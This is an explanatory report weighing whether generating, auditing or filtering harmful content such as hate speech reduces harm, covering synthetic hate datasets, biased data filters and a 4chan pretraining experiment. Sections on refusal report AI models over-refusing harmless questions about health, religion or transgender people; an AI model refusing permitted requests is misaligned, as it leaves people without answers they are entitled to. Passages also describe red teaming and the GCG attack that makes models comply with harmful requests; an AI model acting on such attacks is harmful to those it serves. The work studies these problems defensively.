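# Does studying or generating harmful content reduce harm more than avoiding it?

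## The choice between engaging with harmful content and avoiding it

AI developers and researchers who want to protect people from hateful, abusive, sexual or dangerous material usually have to handle some of it themselves. For example, a hate-speech detector learns from labelled examples to classify messages as hateful or not. A team building one can use only examples that others have already collected, or it can have language models write thousands of new hateful sentences. People disagree about whether generating new examples reduces harm, and the same disagreement arises over abusive images and weapons knowledge.

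Existing examples of hateful content have gaps. In *PersonaHate*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that the three most frequent target groups in HateXplain, a widely used collection of posts from Twitter and the social network Gab, make up 44.4% of the labelled posts, while the ten least frequent together make up 2.7%. Detectors also perform unevenly across types of hate. Llama Guard 3, a classifier from Meta, scored 89.6 on hate about religion and 78.3 on hate about sexuality. These are F1 scores, which run from 0 to 100 and combine the share of flagged material that is actually hateful with the share of hateful material that the detector catches.

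Zhang and colleagues chose to generate hateful content. They had eight language models write 791,283 short passages about 34 identity groups in the voices of invented speakers, and at least four of six automated judges labelled 109,788 of the passages hateful. Generation cost about $120 in fees and took about 40 hours on a graphics processor. The team then drew a training set of 67,452 passages, half of them hateful, from the output. Training the language model Llama-3.1-8B on this set raised its average F1 on four outside test collections from 70.7 to 78.4.

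### Five different acts

Harmful content is text, images or instructions that injure people when someone makes, sees or uses them, such as hate speech, sexual abuse imagery and weapons knowledge. In *Handling and Presenting Harmful Text in NLP Research*, Kirk, Birhane and colleagues (2022) treat hateful text as harmful both in itself and through its likely effects, but they add that a given passage will not injure everyone who reads it. Much depends on the reader, the writer and the setting, so the same slur may do less harm in a hate speech detector's training data than in somebody's inbox.

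Engagement with harmful content can mean any of five acts, which people who argue about "working with" such material often fail to distinguish. Reading or labelling it exposes the reader but doesn't add to the supply. Auditing means searching an existing collection to learn what it contains, which may take a lot of reading or very little. Generating it adds to the supply. Training a model on it changes what the model can do, in ways that depend on the model. For example, a detector learns to label insults, while a chatbot may learn to write them. Publishing gives strangers access to the material or to a tool that makes it. Avoidance means declining these acts, by filtering the content out of data, refusing to produce it or not researching it at all.

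Researchers routinely accept some of these and reject others. Zhang and colleagues used hateful posts from the message board 4chan to work out what sort of speaker might have written them, then excluded the posts from the training set. For *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) collected 16,524 responses from nine language models, 5,054 of them hateful, and restricted access to the dataset. They also had a language model do nearly all of the labelling and compared its labels with human ones on a sample of 900. They did this because the dataset was large, not to spare anyone distress, but it meant that people read far less of the material. The automated labels matched the human ones in 87.6% of the sample, so the reduced exposure came with some error.

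Kirk and colleagues also distinguish between sought and unsought harmful content. Researchers seek out harmful content when it is their subject, for example to compile a hate-speech dataset. Unsought content turns up in work on something else, such as web text collected to train a translation system. Sought content is denser, but researchers expect it and can prepare. They are unprepared for unsought content, which can pass into the model if nobody notices it.

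Kirk and colleagues argue that avoiding all research with some risk of harm is "untenable", because harmful content is already in many datasets and in the world. This is a good argument against a blanket refusal, which hardly anyone defends. It supports auditing most directly, because a developer who has scraped the web holds the material whether or not anyone looks at it. It is a much weaker argument for generating harmful content, because a hateful sentence that nobody has written yet is not already in the data. Kirk and colleagues also ask for safeguards for everyone who handles or reads harmful text, and say that child abuse and terrorism material is likely to need more.

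### How a model is made, and where the choice comes up

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model predicts text well. Developers begin by collecting documents, mostly from the internet, and cleaning them. This step includes data filtering, which removes documents, passages or images that developers do not want the model to learn from. A filter can be as crude as a list of forbidden words, or it can be a classifier trained on labelled harmful examples. Building such a classifier requires someone to engage with harmful content so that it can be kept out of the model's training data.

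Pretraining comes next and is the largest stage. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence on general-purpose AI, developers train the model on billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model has learned a broad range of patterns but has not yet been trained in how to behave, so it may continue an abusive post as readily as a recipe. Image generators also learn from huge collections of pictures, and the contents matter in the same way. People can use a generator trained on images of nudity to make fake intimate pictures of someone without consent.

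Post-training then shapes how the model behaves. Developers train it on examples of good answers, or have people rate its answers and reward the kind they rate highly. Much of a chatbot's tendency to refuse harmful requests comes from this stage. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen dataset. Developers use it during post-training. If the model's weights are public, outsiders can also fine-tune it, either for good purposes, as Zhang and colleagues did to make their detectors, or to remove the refusals.

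Models differ greatly in how often they refuse. Becker and colleagues gave each of their nine models 1,836 prompts, some designed to get around refusals. GPT-5-nano, from OpenAI, produced no hate speech and refused 1,521 times. Mistral-Instruct, a freely downloadable model, produced 1,253 hateful responses.

A finished product usually adds other software around the model. This can include a safety classifier, which screens what users type and what the model answers, and blocks whatever it classifies as harmful. Anyone who downloads the model's weights can run them without the classifier. Red teaming, in which people or programs deliberately try to make a system produce harmful output, mostly happens after training and before release, though attackers keep trying after release. The *International AI Safety Report* describes a public effort that gathered over 60,000 successful attacks on leading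 models. Developers feed such attacks back into training so that the model learns to resist them.

Because developers decide on each of these steps separately, they can keep a kind of content out of pretraining and still pay testers to look for it in the finished model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which came out of a meeting of more than 100 scientists, officials and company staff from 13 countries, combines the two approaches. It recommends that developers share filters for child sexual abuse material and bioweapon protocols because "no developer benefits from this content in their corpus". It also counts red teaming among the pillars of risk assessment. Such testing can show that a filter missed something, and developers can do it without training the model on the filtered material.

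### The two positions

People who favour engagement point out that harmful material is already in circulation and already inside the systems. A developer who declines to look at it loses track of it without removing it. Filters that nobody examines remove the wrong things. Kirk and colleagues warn that deleting text with words such as "gay" or "sex" can delete the language in which whole communities talk about sexual health. Detectors miss what their training examples did not cover. Developers need specific examples of a failure before they can train a model out of it, and it is better for a tester to produce those examples than an attacker. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) summarises work that goes further, arguing that a model which has seen toxic text in pretraining is easier to correct later. If that is right, even filtering toxic text out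 of the pretraining data can be a mistake. On this view, a researcher who avoids harmful content leaves the harm with the people it targets, who never had the option of avoiding it.

The argument against engaging with harmful content is that it does harm now for protection that may never come. Labellers can suffer trauma from reading abuse day after day. Material made for defence also works for attack. Human judges thought a person had written 59.0% of the passages they examined from Zhang and colleagues, and that realism would be as useful in a hate campaign as it is in training data. Researchers who make such material acknowledge the risk. *Beyond Static Benchmarks* (2026), which describes a method for generating harmful posts to test detectors, names propaganda and disinformation as possible uses. *ToxSyn-PT* (2025), a collection of machine-written toxic Portuguese aimed at minorities,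 warns that others could train models to produce hate speech in the same way. Nobody can recall a file once it is public. The people shown in abusive images did not agree to become research material, and improving a classifier does not change that. Leaving knowledge out of a model's training data can also protect in a way that later correction does not. The *Singapore Consensus* cites an experiment in which a model trained without text on biological hazards was over ten times more resistant to learning that material afterwards than models with safeguards added after pretraining. Anyone who proposes to handle harmful material should therefore have to show that nothing safer would work.

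### Compared with what?

Choosing between engaging with harmful content and avoiding it requires comparing the harm that follows if a team goes ahead with the harm that follows if it takes its next best option. Reading hate speech is unpleasant and generating it creates more of it, but these effects are only one side of the comparison.

Avoiding harmful content very often leaves it in circulation. Zhang and colleagues cite a survey by UNESCO and the polling company Ipsos in which 67% of internet users had met hate speech online. Results from Becker and colleagues suggest that machine-written hate is also easy to get, since anyone whom GPT-5-nano refuses can download Mistral-Instruct. A research team that generates hateful sentences and keeps them on its own server therefore adds little to what a hostile person could already get. This argument weakens as the material gets rarer. It is reasonable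 for insults, which are everywhere, but poor for a weapon protocol that few people understand. It also doesn't settle whether to publish the material, because a clean, sorted, labelled collection may be more useful to an attacker than the same material scattered over the web.

The choice also depends on whether a different method would work, which researchers tend not to ask. O'Neill, Miller and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, called generating potentially harmful content "a necessity" for designing and testing systems that detect it. They had one language model write prompts meant to fool a second model, the judge. People labeled the prompts, and the researchers retrained the judge on them. Over five rounds and 250 generated prompts, the judge's accuracy on a held-out test rose from 80% to 98.1%, compared with 85% for GPT-4. Generating the prompts clearly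 helped, but the researchers compared the judge only with models that had no such training and with a model that saw examples only in its prompt. To show that generation was necessary, they would have needed to compare it with a judge trained on as many prompts from another source.

*PersonaHate* permits a better comparison, and the gain from its generated data depends on the baseline. Training on that data raised Llama-3.1-8B's score by 7.7 points over the untrained model. It raised the average score of Cardiff-RoBERTa, a detector already trained on 13 English hate-speech datasets, by half a point, from 78.5 to 79.0, and lowered its score on one of the four test collections from 90.8 to 84.6. Zhang and colleagues also asked Llama-3.1-70B, a much larger model, whether each message was hateful. With no training on the generated passages, it averaged 81.1, higher than any detector they trained.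 If accuracy on familiar kinds of hate were the only concern, the team would not have needed to generate its 109,788 hateful passages.

Speed and novelty are reasons to engage with harmful content. Large models are slow and costly to run on every message on a platform. The best small detector that Zhang and colleagues trained from scratch was about eleven times faster than a 32-billion-parameter model and scored only 1.4 points lower. They also tested six topics on which hate had emerged more recently, including mask-wearing and the war in Ukraine. Training on 540 generated and labelled examples raised Llama-3.1-8B's score on these topics from 61.0 to 76.7, while GPT-4o-mini, the best of the models not trained on the examples, scored 69.8. That comparison did not include Llama-3.1-70B, so there may be a substitute for training on generated examples here too.

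## What filters and refusals remove besides harm

Most avoidance is automatic, because nobody can read a scrape of the whole web. Developers use software to delete whatever looks harmful, and it deletes harmless text too. Critics of avoidance argue that this loss falls mainly on writing by and about the people whom abuse targets, and that models then work worse for those people, which the critics call erasure. An even loss would hardly matter, since the web has text to spare. If the critics are right, filtering can entrench some of the harm that developers use it to prevent.

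### How a filter decides what to drop

The simplest filter is a word list. The software deletes any document that contains a listed word, regardless of how often the word appears or what surrounds it. A list that includes "sex" therefore removes advice on sexual health along with pornography, the loss Kirk and colleagues warned about.

A toxicity classifier learns from comments that people have labeled toxic or non-toxic. It gives each new document a score between 0 and 1, and developers delete everything above a threshold they choose. A lower threshold catches more abuse but also deletes more harmless text.

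A classifier takes in the whole sentence, so it could in principle learn that "I am gay" is harmless and that an insult containing the word "gay" is not. It often fails to learn this because of two faults in its training examples, which Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) describe in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*. Much abuse targets minorities, so the words that name them are unusually common in toxic comments, and a classifier learns to treat those words as a sign of toxicity. Labellers are also often unfamiliar with African American English, a variety with its own grammar that many African Americans speak, and they mark ordinary sentences in it as toxic.

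Reclaimed slurs are harder to filter. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) notes that a slur is less offensive when a member of the insulted group uses it, and a web page often doesn't show who wrote it. The paper also notes that people can be hateful without using any forbidden word. A word list can therefore remove a support forum where people repeat the slurs they have been called, while leaving in a politely worded essay arguing that they deserved the abuse.

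### A worked example

A classifier can look accurate overall and still perform badly for one group. In an invented example, a developer has 950,000 documents in dialect A and 50,000 in dialect B, and 2% of the documents in each dialect are abusive. The classifier catches 80% of the abuse in both dialects, but it wrongly flags 2% of the harmless documents in dialect A and 20% of those in dialect B.

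| Invented example | Dialect A | Dialect B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless documents | 931,000 | 49,000 |
| Abusive documents | 19,000 | 1,000 |
| Harmless documents deleted | 18,620 | 9,800 |
| Abusive documents deleted | 15,200 | 800 |
| Documents left | 916,180 | 39,400 |

The filter deletes 2.9% of the harmless documents overall, which a developer might accept, but writers in dialect B lose a fifth of their harmless documents, and their share of the collection falls from 5% to 4.1%. They are no more abusive than anyone else in this example, so the whole difference comes from the classifier's errors. Because abuse is rare in both dialects, even a fairly good filter deletes a lot of harmless text for each abusive document it catches. Harmless documents make up 55% of the deletions in dialect A and 92% in dialect B.

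### The C4 audit

Dodge and colleagues looked for this pattern in C4, a collection of English web pages from April 2019 used to train models such as T5. C4's creators had deleted every page containing a word from the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words". The list's original purpose was to keep such words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions.

Dodge and colleagues rebuilt the collection without the word list and compared the two versions. The list had removed 30 million of 395 million documents, or about 8%. Those documents held 42 billion of the 198 billion words and punctuation marks, or 21%, so they were on average more than three times as long as the documents that stayed. A filter that removes a document for containing a single listed word would tend to remove longer documents, because they have more chances to contain one.

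Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the removed pages into 50 clusters by topic. Sixteen clusters, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others dealt with science, medicine, health, law and politics. The other 69% were not necessarily harmless, since a page can be hateful without being sexual. The researchers also found that pages mentioning a sexual orientation were more likely to be removed than pages mentioning a race or ethnicity. They read a random sample of the removed pages and judged 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" to be non-offensive or non-sexual. Several of these were about same-sex marriage or dating. In this sample, the list mostly removed the kind of page it was meant to, but it also removed many others.

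The largest differences were between dialects. Dodge and colleagues classified each document by variety of English, using a model trained on 60 million tweets and census data on where the tweets came from. The word list removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% in White-aligned English. After filtering, African American English made up 0.07% of C4.

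The 42% figure is less reliable than it looks. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) asked three native speakers of African American English to check 1,054 texts from C4 that the same classifier had labelled as that dialect. The speakers found features of the dialect in 44.7% of the texts where the classifier's confidence was lowest, and in only 23.0% of those where it was highest. Many of the texts without these features were lists of search terms and names of artists such as Lil Wayne, so some of what the word list removed was probably spam that mentioned rappers. But the classifier's errors don't seem to explain all of the bias. Deas and colleagues also ran a second classifier, which detects grammatical features such as "he be driving", and found that the word list had made every one of those features rarer.

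### What the models lose

Removing people from the data harms them only if the resulting models work worse for them. Xu and colleagues tested something close to this on GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. They tried four ways of making it less toxic, all of which relied on labelled comments. One fine-tuned the model on harmless comments. The other three did not change its weights, but used a classifier or a second model to steer its output away from abuse or to pick the least toxic of ten attempts.

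The researchers measured perplexity, which expresses how badly a model predicts the next word of a text. One detoxification technique multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in White-aligned English and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minorities. Before detoxification, GPT-2's perplexity was already about three times higher on African American English than on White-aligned English. With a second technique, which has an adjustable strength, it was almost 400 times higher at high strength. Crowd workers who compared the models' continuations of half-finished tweets also rated the detoxified models lower for African American English, mainly because they changed the subject. Detoxification therefore made the gap between the dialects much worse, but there would still have been a gap without it.

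In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) filtered the training dataset C4 with Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier. They deleted documents that scored above a threshold, and trained a model on the remainder for each of three thresholds. A threshold of 0.2 left 85% of C4, 0.1 left 57%, and 0.05 left 22%. Perspective's scores are meant to be the probability that a text is toxic, and only 0.6% of C4 scores 0.5 or higher. Lowering the threshold from 0.1 to 0.05 removed another 131 million documents, all of which the classifier had rated at least 90% likely to be non-toxic.

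The stricter filters did make the models less toxic. Welbl and colleagues had each model continue each harmless prompt 25 times and counted the prompts that led to at least one toxic continuation. The share was 44% for the model trained on all of C4 and 17% for the model trained on the most heavily filtered version. It was only 5% when they trained on all of C4 and used a separate classifier to reject toxic continuations. An output classifier can have the same biases as a data filter, but developers can replace it without retraining the model.

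Welbl and colleagues found that their methods also made the models worse at covering texts about marginalised groups and texts in those groups' dialects. Both experiments used models that are very small by today's standards, and a much larger model might need fewer examples of a dialect to handle it well. Xu and colleagues expect that having to change how they write to be understood by a system harms people, but they tested only the models and didn't measure this harm.

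### Do newer filters still do it?

Developers still use filters like those that removed so much of C4, alongside newer ones based on classifiers. Deas and colleagues tested 16 automated filters for language, toxicity and quality on a more recent collection of web text, and 13 were more likely to remove African American English than White-aligned English. They compared average scores, which shows the direction of the bias but not how much text a developer would lose. They also selected the texts using the dialect classifier that their own annotators had found unreliable.

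In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) took five samples of web pages from August 2024, each with about 128,000 mentions of named people, and counted how many mentions each filter would remove. They grouped the people by gender and by whether their origins were Western or post-colonial. The post-colonial category includes minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans.

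| Share of mentions removed | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| HateBase list of slurs | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Classifier used for the Dolma collection | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| profanity-check, a classifier | 0.21% | 0.89% | 0.22% | 0.52% |
| Perspective API | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% |

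Women lose more than men under nearly every filter, but the losses are small, partly because Stranisci and Hardmeier removed single sentences, while the makers of C4 deleted whole pages. Another reason is that Stranisci and Hardmeier counted only people with an entry in Wikidata, a public database, so their figures describe actors and politicians better than they describe other people. Among Western women, the filters removed pornographic actors most often. Some of the gap may therefore reflect sexual content that developers meant to exclude, but these women are removed from the data either way.

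Quality filters, which keep documents that resemble a trusted source, removed far more mentions of people than harm filters did. Two of them removed between 11% and 45% of mentions, affecting men more than women. They were poor at removing harmful content, and the one modelled on Wikipedia kept about nine-tenths of the sentences that the other filters had flagged. Much of what is missing from training data is missing for reasons unrelated to avoiding harmful content.

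The most recent audit also covers safety classifiers, which block text when a model is in use. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) ran four data filters and three safety classifiers over web sentences that mention gender or origin. Llama Guard 3 flagged 38.1% of sentences mentioning transgender people and 21.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. Qwen3Guard flagged 68.3% and 43.6%, respectively. Both classifiers, and the third, MD-Judge, also flagged mentions of women more often than mentions of men. One of the data filters, a list of slurs, flagged transgender mentions slightly less often than cisgender ones because it contains no slurs aimed at transgender people.

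The researchers calculated these percentages on 72,659 sentences that at least one data filter had already flagged. Within that pool, sentences that mentioned a transgender person were more likely to be flagged, but this doesn't mean that Llama Guard blocks 38% of everything written about transgender people. The higher rate could reflect bias, or those sentences may have been sexual more often.

Two linguistics students read 500 of the sentences and said which they would remove. They would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged and 91.3% of what the safety classifiers flagged. One filter had flagged a description of how a doctor examines a wart. The sample deliberately included many sentences on which the systems disagreed, which makes the systems look worse than they would on typical text, and only two students judged it. The students also found no simple rule for what to remove. They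 marked 41 sentences for removal because the sentences treated sex workers as commodities, but kept 22 fairly similar ones because sex workers would otherwise disappear from the data.

### Refusal as avoidance

A model can also refuse to discuss a subject it has learned about. Harmless requests may use the same words as harmful ones, as when a teenager asks how an infection spreads, a pupil asks what a regime's propaganda claimed, a person describes abuse they suffered, or a campaigner wants help answering a racist post. A model that reacts to the words alone refuses them all. Xu and colleagues cite Zo, a Microsoft chatbot that in 2018 would talk about Christianity but not about Islam.

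Over-refusal means refusing a harmless request, and researchers measure it with harmless questions that sound dangerous. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), for example, used 214 safe prompts from the XSTest collection and 962 from OR-Bench, which covers ten sensitive subjects. A second model classified each response as a direct answer, a direct refusal or an indirect refusal, and the over-refusal rate was the share of responses in either refusal category.

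Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, gave 5,914 benign prompts from these and similar collections to six leading commercial models, including Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and found that they answer nearly everything in the classic collections. Refusals seem to depend more on what the user wants to do than on the topic. When Jordan took 265 refused requests for something usable, such as instructions, and asked instead for an explanation of the same topic, the models answered 263 of them every time. On this evidence, a pupil who asks about propaganda should usually get an answer, though a campaigner who wants a finished text to post might not.

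Part of the improvement may be specific to the tests. The older collections are public, so developers can train against them, and good results on them don't guarantee the same on new questions. Some refusals are also close to random. When Jordan repeated refused prompts four times, each model refused between 9 and 144 of them only some of the time. A user who gives up after one refusal might have gotten an answer by trying again.

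Results for medical questions are similar. *HealMed* (2026), a test of medical knowledge in nine languages, asked four models 3,600 open-ended questions each. GPT-4o, the oldest, refused 0.44%, GPT-5.4 refused 0.06%, o4-mini refused 0.03% and Gemini 3 Flash refused none. The test counted an answer as a refusal only if it contained no useful information, so it missed evasive or incomplete answers. It also reported refusals by language and not by subject, so models could refuse questions about contraception more often than questions about cholesterol without the results showing it.

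GPT-4o refused 2.0% of the questions in Zulu and 1.5% of those in Swahili, which accounts for 14 of its 16 refusals. The numbers are tiny, and newer models have mostly stopped refusing, but most refusals again affected speakers of languages that are scarce in training data. A model's refusal rate also doesn't count questions blocked by a safety classifier that a company runs in front of it. If a classifier like those in the 2026 audit blocks a question about being transgender, the user gets no answer even if the model would have given one.

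### Can better filters repair the loss?

Defenders of filtering reply that these losses are a reason to improve filters, not to keep abusive content in the training data. Developers can train more careful classifiers, rebalance the data that remains, or add good text by and about the groups that lost the most coverage. OpenAI tried rebalancing when it built an image generator.

OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations*, a post from 2022, reports that filtering harmful images out of the training data made an image model more biased toward men. The company trained classifiers to remove sexual and violent images from hundreds of millions of captioned pictures. It set them to catch nearly all such images, accepting many false alarms, and they removed about 5% of the collection, most of it harmless. Afterwards the word "woman" was 14% less frequent in the captions, while "man" was only 6% less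 frequent. When asked for "a ceo", a model trained on the unfiltered data produced more men than women, and one trained on the filtered data produced almost only men. OpenAI suspected that the original pictures showed women in sexual contexts more often than men, and that the classifiers might also be biased.

The company kept the filter, so the explicit pictures stayed out, but it gave the remaining pictures different weights. It trained another classifier to guess whether a picture came from the filtered or the unfiltered collection. A picture given an 80% chance of coming from the unfiltered collection counted four times in training, because pictures like it were four times as common before filtering as after it. This reduced the change in frequency to about 1% for both "man" and "woman", and the model's output again looked much like that of the unfiltered model. For the next version,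 according to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card*, the company loosened its broad filters and added narrower ones for material such as graphic sexualisation, which let it keep more pictures and reduced the bias against generating women.

This is good evidence that a developer can avoid harmful images and undo much of the damage to representation. But reweighting only restores a group's share of the data. If a filter deletes every picture of breastfeeding, counting the remaining pictures of women more heavily doesn't bring any of them back. Reweighting also works best when plenty of good material remains. To offset the removal rates in C4, each remaining document in African American English would have to count about 1.6 times as much as one in White-aligned English, and African American English would still make up roughly a tenth of one percent of the data. Much of that extra weight would go to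 song lyrics and spam.

Better classifiers help too, but the threshold for removing text matters as much as the classifier's quality. In the 2025 comparison, Stranisci and Hardmeier deleted only sentences that scored 0.8 or higher, and Perspective API removed sentences mentioning men and women at almost equal rates. It flagged only 459 sentences, while the other two classifiers each flagged more than 2,000, so part of its fairness came from removing very little. Welbl and colleagues used the same classifier with thresholds of 0.2 and below, and their models lost coverage of minorities.

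Adding data is hard because text in a dialect isn't always written by people who speak it. Annotators working with Deas and colleagues reviewed texts in filtered C4 that showed features of African American English, and thought 51% were unlikely to come from a native speaker. Most of those did not look human-written, and some came from corporate accounts imitating the dialect to sell things. The annotators judged 28.9% of the dialect texts inappropriate for a model to generate and 24.5% stereotyping, although they agreed little with one another on either judgment. Both rates were higher in the unfiltered version, so just turning off the word list would have increased the stereotyping. Transcripts of ordinary conversation would be better, and most of the filters were less likely to remove them than lyrics and tweets, but few exist online. Deas and colleagues also warn that collecting more text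 without a community's consent can expose its members to new privacy risks.

All of these repairs require some engagement with harmful content, though often not much. OpenAI found the gender gap in minutes by comparing output from two models and counting words in captions, without anyone looking at an explicit picture. Training its filters did require people to label explicit pictures, but the company started with a few hundred examples per category and chose many of the later ones so that labellers mostly saw harmless images the classifier had wrongly flagged. Dodge and colleagues relied mainly on automated tools and read a small sample themselves. They also found harm that the filter had missed. The emotionally charged words near "Arab" were less often positive than those near "Jewish", and a model trained on C4 showed a matching bias, although the researchers did not show that the text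 caused it.

The evidence on erasure therefore supports reading and auditing what a filter removes, but not keeping abuse in the training data. It has no bearing on whether anyone should generate more abuse. We also can't use it to estimate how much the largest commercial models have lost, because their developers rarely publish enough to check. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports and found that developers had become less open about filtering. Most had not released the scripts outsiders would need to repeat it, and recent reports tended to describe it only in very general terms.

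## Training on harmful text so that behaviour is easier to correct

A model that has seen toxic text may be easier to correct later, which would be a reason to keep such text even if filters deleted nothing by mistake. This argument grew out of a finding by Longpre and colleagues (2023) that filtering toxic text out of the pretraining data made models worse at recognising toxicity and at answering questions on most subjects. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe the resulting dilemma, in which keeping the toxic text makes the base model abusive but removing it makes the model less capable. They argue that developers should judge the model after post-training. Few people use a base model as it comes, so a more abusive one may not matter if post-training then removes more of the abuse.

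### Why toxic text might help

As a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. A concept such as toxicity often corresponds to a direction in the space of those numbers, so the activations for an insult lie further along it than those for a recipe. Steering makes the output less toxic by shifting the activations away from this direction while the model runs.

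Steering a model away from toxicity has side effects because the model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so the directions for those concepts have to overlap. If the toxicity direction were close to the direction for slang, the steering would also make the model worse at slang. The less the toxicity direction overlaps with the others, the harder a developer can steer before the model's general ability suffers.

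Li and colleagues call this overlap entanglement. They give each feature, meaning a concept or pattern that the model represents, a direction v of length 1. The entanglement of feature i is

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, taken over all other features j.

For vectors of length 1, the product vᵢ · vⱼ is the cosine of the angle between them. It is 0 for directions at right angles, 1 for identical directions and −1 for opposite ones. The sign doesn't matter in the definition, because pushing along one direction disturbs an opposite direction as much as an identical one.

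One feature can have a clear direction only if others are more crowded. For example, suppose three features share two dimensions. If they are spread out evenly, each has an entanglement of 0.5. If one is nearly at right angles to the other two, its entanglement drops close to 0, but the other two almost coincide and theirs rises close to 1.

However a model arranges N features in M dimensions, the largest entanglement is at least √((N − M) / ((N − 1) × M)). For 12 features in 4 dimensions, this is √(8 / 44), or about 0.43, so at least one feature overlaps with another by at least that much. The bound doesn't determine which features overlap least with others, but Li and colleagues suspected that it would be the ones that are common in the training data.

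They tested this on a toy model of that size. Three artificial generators each produced four sequences, making 12 features, and a network with 4 dimensions learned to predict them. The researchers varied how much data one generator supplied and trained ten networks on each mixture. When that generator's sequences were rare, they were more entangled than the others. As they became more common, their entanglement fell towards the average for the rest, about 0.8. By analogy, a filtered collection such as C4 contains so little abuse that a model trained on it may never form a clear direction for toxicity.

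### The 4chan experiment

Li and colleagues then tried the idea on Olmo-1B, an open language model with about a billion weights. They pretrained versions of it on C4 plus posts from 4chan, keeping the amount of C4 constant while raising the 4chan share from 0 to 25% in steps of five percentage points. Total training data ranged from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They trained each version twice.

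To test whether toxicity had become easier to detect, the researchers trained a simple classifier on the activations of each attention head, one of the many small components that make up a layer. Average accuracy was only about one percentage point higher with 25% 4chan text in the training data than with none. But more heads had highly accurate classifiers, which matters because steering acted only on the 30 heads with the most accurate ones.

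Li and colleagues also listed the 50 vocabulary entries closest to the toxicity direction in each model. They counted about 6 toxic entries for the clean model and 11 for the one trained on 4chan. The 4chan model's list includes "stupid" and "worst", but also "Jew" and "Jews", and the clean model's list includes "Gay" and "rapper". Both toxicity directions seem to partly reflect mentions of groups that are often abused, the same fault that makes filters delete harmless text. Steering could therefore make a model less likely to mention those groups at all, which the researchers did not test.

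The toxicity tests used 3,000 prompts from each of two collections. Toxigen contains statements about 13 demographic groups, and Real Toxicity Prompts contains unfinished texts chosen because they led GPT-2 to produce abuse. Perspective API scored the toxicity of the models' continuations from 0 to 100. The last column of the table gives the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary web text and so how much the steering damaged it.

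| Pretraining data and steering | Toxigen | Real Toxicity Prompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, none | 41.40 | 31.15 | 2.60 |
| Clean, weak | 36.30 | 24.83 | 2.63 |
| Clean, medium | 28.31 | 20.41 | 2.72 |
| Clean, strong | 19.82 | 13.33 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan, none | 49.50 | 46.08 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan, weak | 16.25 | 20.09 | 2.65 |
| 10% 4chan, medium | 8.19 | 14.28 | 2.85 |
| 10% 4chan, strong | 2.63 | 7.11 | 3.23 |

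Without steering, the model trained on 4chan text was more toxic than the clean model on both Toxigen and Real Toxicity Prompts. With weak steering, it was less toxic than the clean model on both tests. Its Toxigen score fell to 16.25, while the clean model's fell to 36.30. The two steered models had nearly the same loss, so the comparison is fair.

With heavier steering, the 4chan model's advantage depends on the test. Medium steering of the 4chan model and strong steering of the clean one damaged them about equally (losses of 2.85 and 2.88). At those settings, the 4chan model was far less toxic on Toxigen (8.19 against 19.82) but slightly more toxic on Real Toxicity Prompts (14.28 against 13.33). The posts came from 4chan's "politically incorrect" board, so they may have taught the model more about abuse of demographic groups, which is Toxigen's subject, than about rudeness in general.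 Strong steering of the 4chan model gave the lowest toxicity scores in the table, but it also raised the model's loss to 3.23 and its perplexity by more than 80%.

Results without steering are at least as relevant, since developers mostly correct behaviour in other ways. When the models were only instructed to be respectful, both had a loss of 2.62, and the 4chan model scored lower on Toxigen (29.07 against 32.12) and Real Toxicity Prompts (24.84 against 31.00). The 4chan text made little difference to supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on examples of good answers. The Toxigen score afterwards was 39.27 for the clean model and 37.62 for the one with 10% 4chan text. It helped much more with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers so that it favours the better one. After DPO, the clean model scored 38.86 on Toxigen and 29.67 on Real Toxicity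 Prompts, while the 4chan model scored 27.45 and 13.02 at almost equal loss. The DPO result is probably the best evidence for the argument, because preference training is a normal part of post-training.

Li and colleagues also attacked the models with GCG, a program that searches for strings of characters that make a model comply with harmful requests. Without steering, it succeeded on about 80% of 200 requests against each model. With strong steering, it succeeded on 46% against the clean model and 38.5% against the 4chan model. With 200 requests, that difference could be due to chance, and strong steering also did more damage to the 4chan model.

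Another reason for caution is that the model with 10% 4chan text trained on roughly 2 billion more tokens than the clean one. Li and colleagues found that general knowledge stayed about the same when total training was equal, but they report no such check for toxicity. The models are also very small, and they tell developers to find the right share of toxic text by experiment instead of copying the 10% figure.

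The effect may depend on the total amount of toxic text rather than its share. Welbl and colleagues found that 0.6% of C4 was toxic. At that rate, a trillion-token collection would contain 6 billion toxic tokens, about three times as many as the 4chan text in this experiment. A large developer with an ordinary filter might already have enough toxic text and gain nothing by adding more.

The correction also has to stay in place, because without steering or retraining, the model trained on 4chan is the more toxic of the two. Anyone who downloads its weights can run it without steering, so a company that serves a model from its own computers can accept that risk more easily than one that publishes the weights.

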